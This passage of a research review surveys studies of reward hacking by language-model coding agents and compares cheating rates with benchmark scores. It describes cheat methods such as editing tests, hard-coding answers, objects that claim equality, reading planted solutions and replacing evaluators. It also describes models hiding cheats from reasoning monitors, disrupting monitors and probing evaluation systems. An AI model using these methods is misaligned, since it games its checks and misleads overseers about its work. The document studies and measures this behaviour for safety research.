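The models learned to cheat in most runs where the prompt described these methods, even though the prompt also asked the models not to use them. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was much less consistent. In four runs where Olmo models had learned about the cheats from documents, the average rate of misbehaviour across six tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came from a single test, in which one model framed a colleague 65% of the time.

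Another of the six tests is more relevant here because it checks whether a model will disrupt a monitor. The models from the same four runs did so in 4%, 10%, 9% and 15% of cases. In that minority of cases, they had moved from corrupting a test to interfering with a different kind of oversight.

The documents may have caused part of the effect. Two of the institute's four models misbehaved more after reading them, before any RL, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such increase.

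### When training fails to find the cheat

All these models had help in learning to cheat, from a prompt, a set of documents or a series of tasks that led up to it in steps. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an experiment without such help. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader, and a secure grader to check the results. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the grader's flaw.

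Across many variations of RL, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the graders very slowly or not at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one typical run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew one-fifth as fast as the reward. Much of that gap came from honest solutions with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) had far less trouble in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO for 500 steps on difficult competition problems. The grader was open to the same three cheats that the UK researchers had used. A second grader, not used in training, ran each solution in a way that blocked all three. A submission counted as a cheat only if it contained one of the three methods, passed the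 first grader and failed the second. The researchers checked 400 of these cases by hand and found that all were real cheats.

All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the methods. The share of submissions that passed the flawed grader rose, while the share that passed the strict one stayed close to zero. Telling the models not to cheat only delayed the change and made it somewhat smaller.

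All four models also began to cheat when they had learned about the methods from roughly 49,000 synthetic documents and the prompt never mentioned cheating, even though the documents called the methods misaligned. Llama and Gemma hid the cheat from their written reasoning in nearly every case, and the two Qwen models did so in just under a third of cases. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

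Hu and colleagues also trained models with RL alone, without documents or descriptions. These models rarely passed even the flawed grader, so they had learned neither to solve the problems nor to cheat. This matches EleutherAI's experience, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to.

### What might explain the difference

The outcome of training probably depends largely on whether the model ever tries the cheat, because GRPO strengthens only behavior that occurs in its samples. The runs with documents used groups of 32 attempts at each problem. A cheat that a model tries once in a thousand attempts will appear in about 3% of groups, while one it tries once in a million will appear in about one group in 31,000. Golechha and colleagues found that, before RL, models that had not read the documents never cheated unprompted, while models that had read them did so very occasionally.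 That small difference could determine whether training has any cheating to strengthen.

Problem difficulty also matters. If one attempt in a group of 32 passes by cheating and the rest fail, it gets an advantage of about +5.6. If half the group passes, each success gets only +1, honest or not. The problems in the GRPO study were so hard that cheating was often the only way to pass. EleutherAI chose the Qwen 3 models partly because they were fairly good at coding and could earn more of their reward honestly. A better model may therefore have less to gain from cheating on the same problems, as in the lever example.

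The number of exploits could also matter. Each of the three cheats worked on every competition problem, so each success reinforced a behavior that would work again on the next one. EleutherAI's 26 graders each had a different flaw, and the researchers suspect that a tendency to cheat does not readily transfer from one problem to another in Qwen 3.

A further experiment by EleutherAI supports that suspicion. The researchers finetuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally good at finding them, succeeding in roughly 35% of cases. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

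GPT-OSS is not more likely to cheat in every setting. In the UK institute's runs, both Olmo models learned to cheat from documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Before reading the documents, the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's training, whereas the Olmo models had not yet been trained as assistants. This difference may have affected how readily the models used what they read.

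*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic with training documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. The model went on to reward hack more or less often, depending on what the documents said. Two models with equal coding scores could therefore differ in how often they cheat because they were trained on different documents about cheating.

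## Whether benchmark scores track cheating across coding agents

The most direct way to test whether models with higher benchmark scores cheat more is to measure how often many finished models cheat unprompted and compare those rates with their scores. Several groups made such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Their results conflict, partly because they count different things as cheating. Most also report reward hacking only as a whole, without separating tampering from gaming.

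### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from the coding benchmarks SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 for some input must return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a copy that contradicts it. The agent can read and edit the tests, but the prompt tells it not to change them and to follow the instructions if the two disagree. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, so cheating can be measured without judging the agent's code or motives.

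GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Stronger models generally cheated more, as one would expect if better optimizers exploit whatever they can reach. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

ImpossibleBench also produces part of this trend by counting only successful attempts to cheat. Two models that each try to cheat on 60% of tasks would have cheating rates of 30% and 54% if the first succeeded in half of its attempts and the second in 90%. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier, and they suggest that even cheating can require understanding the codebase.

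A model's ability also affects whether it cheats on ordinary benchmarks. The US standards agency NIST found agents solving hacking challenges from the benchmark Cybench by looking up published walkthroughs. Only the newer, more capable models, o3 and GPT-5, succeeded this way, and GPT-5 did so more often.

The cheating rate also combines tampering with gaming. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated about equally often, at 54% and 50%. Opus 4.1 did so mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of its cheating. GPT-5 used a wider range of methods, and each of these made up more than 14% of its cheating:

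- editing the tests
- returning an object that claims to equal whatever the test compares it with
- counting calls, so that the same input gives a different answer the second time
- writing special cases for the inputs in the test

These figures imply that Opus 4.1 edited tests in roughly 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 in at most about 31%. These estimates are rough because the shares pool two versions of the agent software. Two models with nearly the same cheating rate can therefore tamper at quite different rates.

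The wording of the prompt affected cheating more than the choice of model did. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. None of the prompts significantly changed the models' scores on the original benchmark, so a model's cheating rate could change greatly while its benchmark score stayed about the same.

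Letting agents flag a task for human review had a similar effect. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Answers left within reach

Impossible tasks can only be passed by cheating, which is rarely true of real work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead uses 89 solvable tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. As a temptation to cheat, the agent's files include a folder named "admin" that holds the reference solution and the tests. Software records every time the agent opens the solution or a test.

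| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Opening these files is gaming, because the grader still works as designed. The rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, since an agent could also exploit a flaw that nobody planted. However, the first column may overstate misconduct. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

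The results don't show a trend by model strength. Roth and colleagues did not compare the rates with ability scores, and five models would be too few to establish one. Each figure is based on about 88 runs, so the margin of error in the first column is roughly plus or minus ten percentage points, which makes the top three models hard to tell apart.

Agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks, whereas in ImpossibleBench they cheated more on easier ones. The difference makes sense because honest work can pass a solvable task but never an impossible one. Greater difficulty makes the shortcut more attractive on a solvable task, as in the lever example, but on an impossible task it can only make the cheat harder to carry out.

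Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two other benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four in the test with planted files and least often in ImpossibleBench, so no single benchmark score could predict both rankings.

### Visible and hidden tests

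A third method compares two sets of tests for the same program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming jobs, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined the same features, for example by joining two database tables and grouping the rows in a single query. The measure of reward hacking is

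gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Weaker models, ranked by their scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, had larger gaps. This is the opposite of the trend in ImpossibleBench.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't distinguish cheating from ordinary bugs. An honest agent might pass all the visible tests but fail 30% of the hidden ones because its program's features don't work together. It would have the same gap as an agent that memorized the visible answers and passed 70% of the hidden tests by luck. Some agents did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But stronger models may have smaller gaps mostly because they write better software.

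The gap also grew with task size, measured by the length of the reference program. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Larger tasks give the agent more opportunities to cheat and have more features that can fail together.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how the agents searched for a solution. Each agent repeatedly revised its program, using the visible tests as a guide. More revisions did not reliably close or widen the gap between visible and hidden test results, though the worst gaps often widened. The effect of the search method depended on the agent. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap when it always kept the version with the best visible score, while the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest gap with a branching search.

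### A correlation across models

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models from ten developers once on each of 38 research tasks. The prompt asked the agent to reach a pass mark and neither suggested nor forbade cheating. An evaluator then examined the full record of each run, aided by automatic checks for whether the agent had read hidden answers, changed the grader or hard-coded results.

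All 17 models hacked at least three tasks. The hacking rate was 30.5% on open-ended tasks, where the agent might run an experiment and report the result, and 2.9% on narrow ones, where it had to produce a specific piece of working code. One open-ended task required the agent to certify a model's performance, and every model that ran this task built its own evaluation and graded itself. Huang and colleagues concluded that task structure explained much more of the variation than model identity did.

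They then compared each model's overall hacking rate with its scores on two benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index covers general reasoning and knowledge, and SWE-bench Pro covers software engineering. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 (higher-scoring models always hack less) to +1 (higher-scoring models always hack more).

With so few models, these correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation converts a correlation r into

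z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For the general index, r is 0.11 and n is 16, so z is 0.110 and its 95% margin is 1.96/√13, or 0.544. This gives a range for z of −0.433 to 0.654, which converts back to correlations between −0.41 and 0.57. The same steps for SWE-bench Pro give the second row.

| Benchmark | Models | Rank correlation with hacking rate | Approximate 95% interval |
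|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 16 | 0.11 | −0.41 to 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12 | −0.41 | −0.80 to 0.21 |

The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship, a moderately negative one or none, but they make it unlikely that the general index predicts hacking almost perfectly. With 16 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.50 for its confidence interval to exclude zero. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

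Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The approximation slightly understates the uncertainty in rank correlations, and it treats the models as independent, although OpenAI and Anthropic made eight of the 17. Each model's hacking rate also comes from only 38 runs, and random error in the rates tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

The UK AI Security Institute found no clear trend either. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests that required it to find a hidden string within set rules. The institute thinks training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The margins of error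 are about three percentage points either way, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

These attempts included searching the internet for solutions, which is gaming, and probing the evaluation software, which comes closer to tampering. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

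### The same model before and after RL

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself removes many of the differences between developers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model is the first after further training that included RL on reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

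The second model cheated more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Since RL of this kind is also meant to raise scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, these increases are better evidence of a link than the correlations across models. They also fit the results from the o3 checkpoints, where responsiveness to the grader rose during RL.

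Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings and could not have cheated there even if they had tried. The models may also have earned reward for cheating during training, so it is unclear whether honest success was enough to produce the change. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning.

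Most of the eight settings involved gaming. For example, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In one setting that came closer to tampering, a customer-service agent was supposed to send each customer a link for rating its work, but could withhold the link from angry customers. That would keep bad ratings from being recorded, much as Composer's broken tool calls kept bad rewards out of its training.

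Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting, which often improves benchmark results. All six models they tested cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, though the error bars overlapped for three. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with reasoning turned off as with high effort. Reasoning effort therefore has a weaker and less regular effect on cheating than RL training does.

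### Cheating rates since 2025

Published cheating rates vary widely, even for the same model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so at some point in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench may have encouraged hacking by showing the model the entire scoring function, though its tasks may also have been harder.

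Some of this was clearly tampering. In one case, o3 replaced the function that evaluated its solutions with one that always reported success. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models, but had not measured the rate across models.

METR (2026) later detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating affected METR's estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

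| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The rule for scoring cheating can itself create a correlation between ability and cheating. The correlation rises if cheating counts as success, as on a leaky benchmark, and falls if it counts as failure, because a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly then gets a lower score.

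The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of agents, in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps its test items private so developers can't train on them.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
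| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker. The others come from two news reports, Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Of the 20 models, the seven with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

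In this test, some of the most capable models cheated least, but the test's definition of cheating is broad. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. This is harmful, but it isn't tampering, and some would not call it reward hacking. The overall cheating rate therefore doesn't measure how often an agent interfered with its scorer.

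These rates can't be joined into one trend because the tests differ in their tasks, prompts, agent software and definitions. The drop from GPT-5's 76% in ImpossibleBench to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's test would suggest that OpenAI has almost solved the problem, while the rise from GPT-5's 2.9% on LiveCodeBench to GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% in the UK institute's tests would suggest that the problem is getting worse. Even a single model can compare differently with others depending on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate METR had detected in a public model, but its rate was unremarkable in the UK institute's tests and among the models that Roth and colleagues tested.

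### What could hide a link

Stronger RL could encourage cheating even if better models cheat no more than others, because developers who can afford more RL may also put more work into training against cheating. A hypothetical example with two developers shows how this can reverse the correlation between benchmark scores and cheating.

| Developer | Model | Benchmark score | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
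| A, trains against cheating | Older | 60 | 2% |
| A, trains against cheating | Newer | 70 | 6% |
| B, does not | Older | 40 | 30% |
| B, does not | Newer | 50 | 40% |

Each developer's newer model scores higher and cheats more, but across all four models the rank correlation between score and cheating is −0.6. Differences between developers could also explain Gray Swan's results, since the lowest rates cluster by developer. But a developer's higher-scoring models don't always cheat more, as the Claude models in ImpossibleBench show.

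Training against cheating can also change how much of it testers see. In 2025, METR warned that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It therefore advised checking more carefully if blatant reward hacking disappeared. A year later, it was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. By the same reasoning, a very low rate of detected cheating could mean that a model rarely cheats or that it has learned to hide its cheating.

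Undetected cheating could distort a comparison if stronger models hide it better. Zhong and colleagues tested language-model monitors on runs known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified the wrong behaviour as backward compatibility. Impossible tasks and planted files avoid this problem because they don't depend on a judge, whereas the rates from METR, the UK institute and Huang and colleagues partly do.

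A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. It might behave better under observation, or it might treat the test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes remarked that they were being evaluated. o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs when METR told it that its work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, but METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

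Finally, these studies compare products, not RL algorithms. The models differ in size, pretraining data, RL tasks and safety training, and some ran with different agent software. For instance, Roth and colleagues ran the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in those companies' own coding tools and the two open-weight models in another tool. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of RL, but they compared models with more and less RL, not different RL algorithms. None of these studies trained the same model with two algorithms to see whether the algorithm with the better benchmark score produced more cheating.

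### How far context can move the rate

A single model with fixed weights can cheat at very different rates depending on what it reads before it acts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the faulty test instead. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

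Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each member's submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced this to one line in the team's instructions, which stated that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included this line. Without it, agents on a team with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68.

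A teammate's example had an even larger effect. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The example may have both suggested that cheating was allowed and shown agents code that would pass. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission was only part of the explanation.

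Models differed greatly in their behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid notes that the order of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was different in an earlier study, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

Among three OpenAI models, a single example was enough to change the ranking.

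| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Terra cheated more often than the much older GPT-4.1 when no accepted cheat was visible in a shared file, but less often when one was. Which model a comparison would have found more likely to cheat therefore depended on a single entry in that file.
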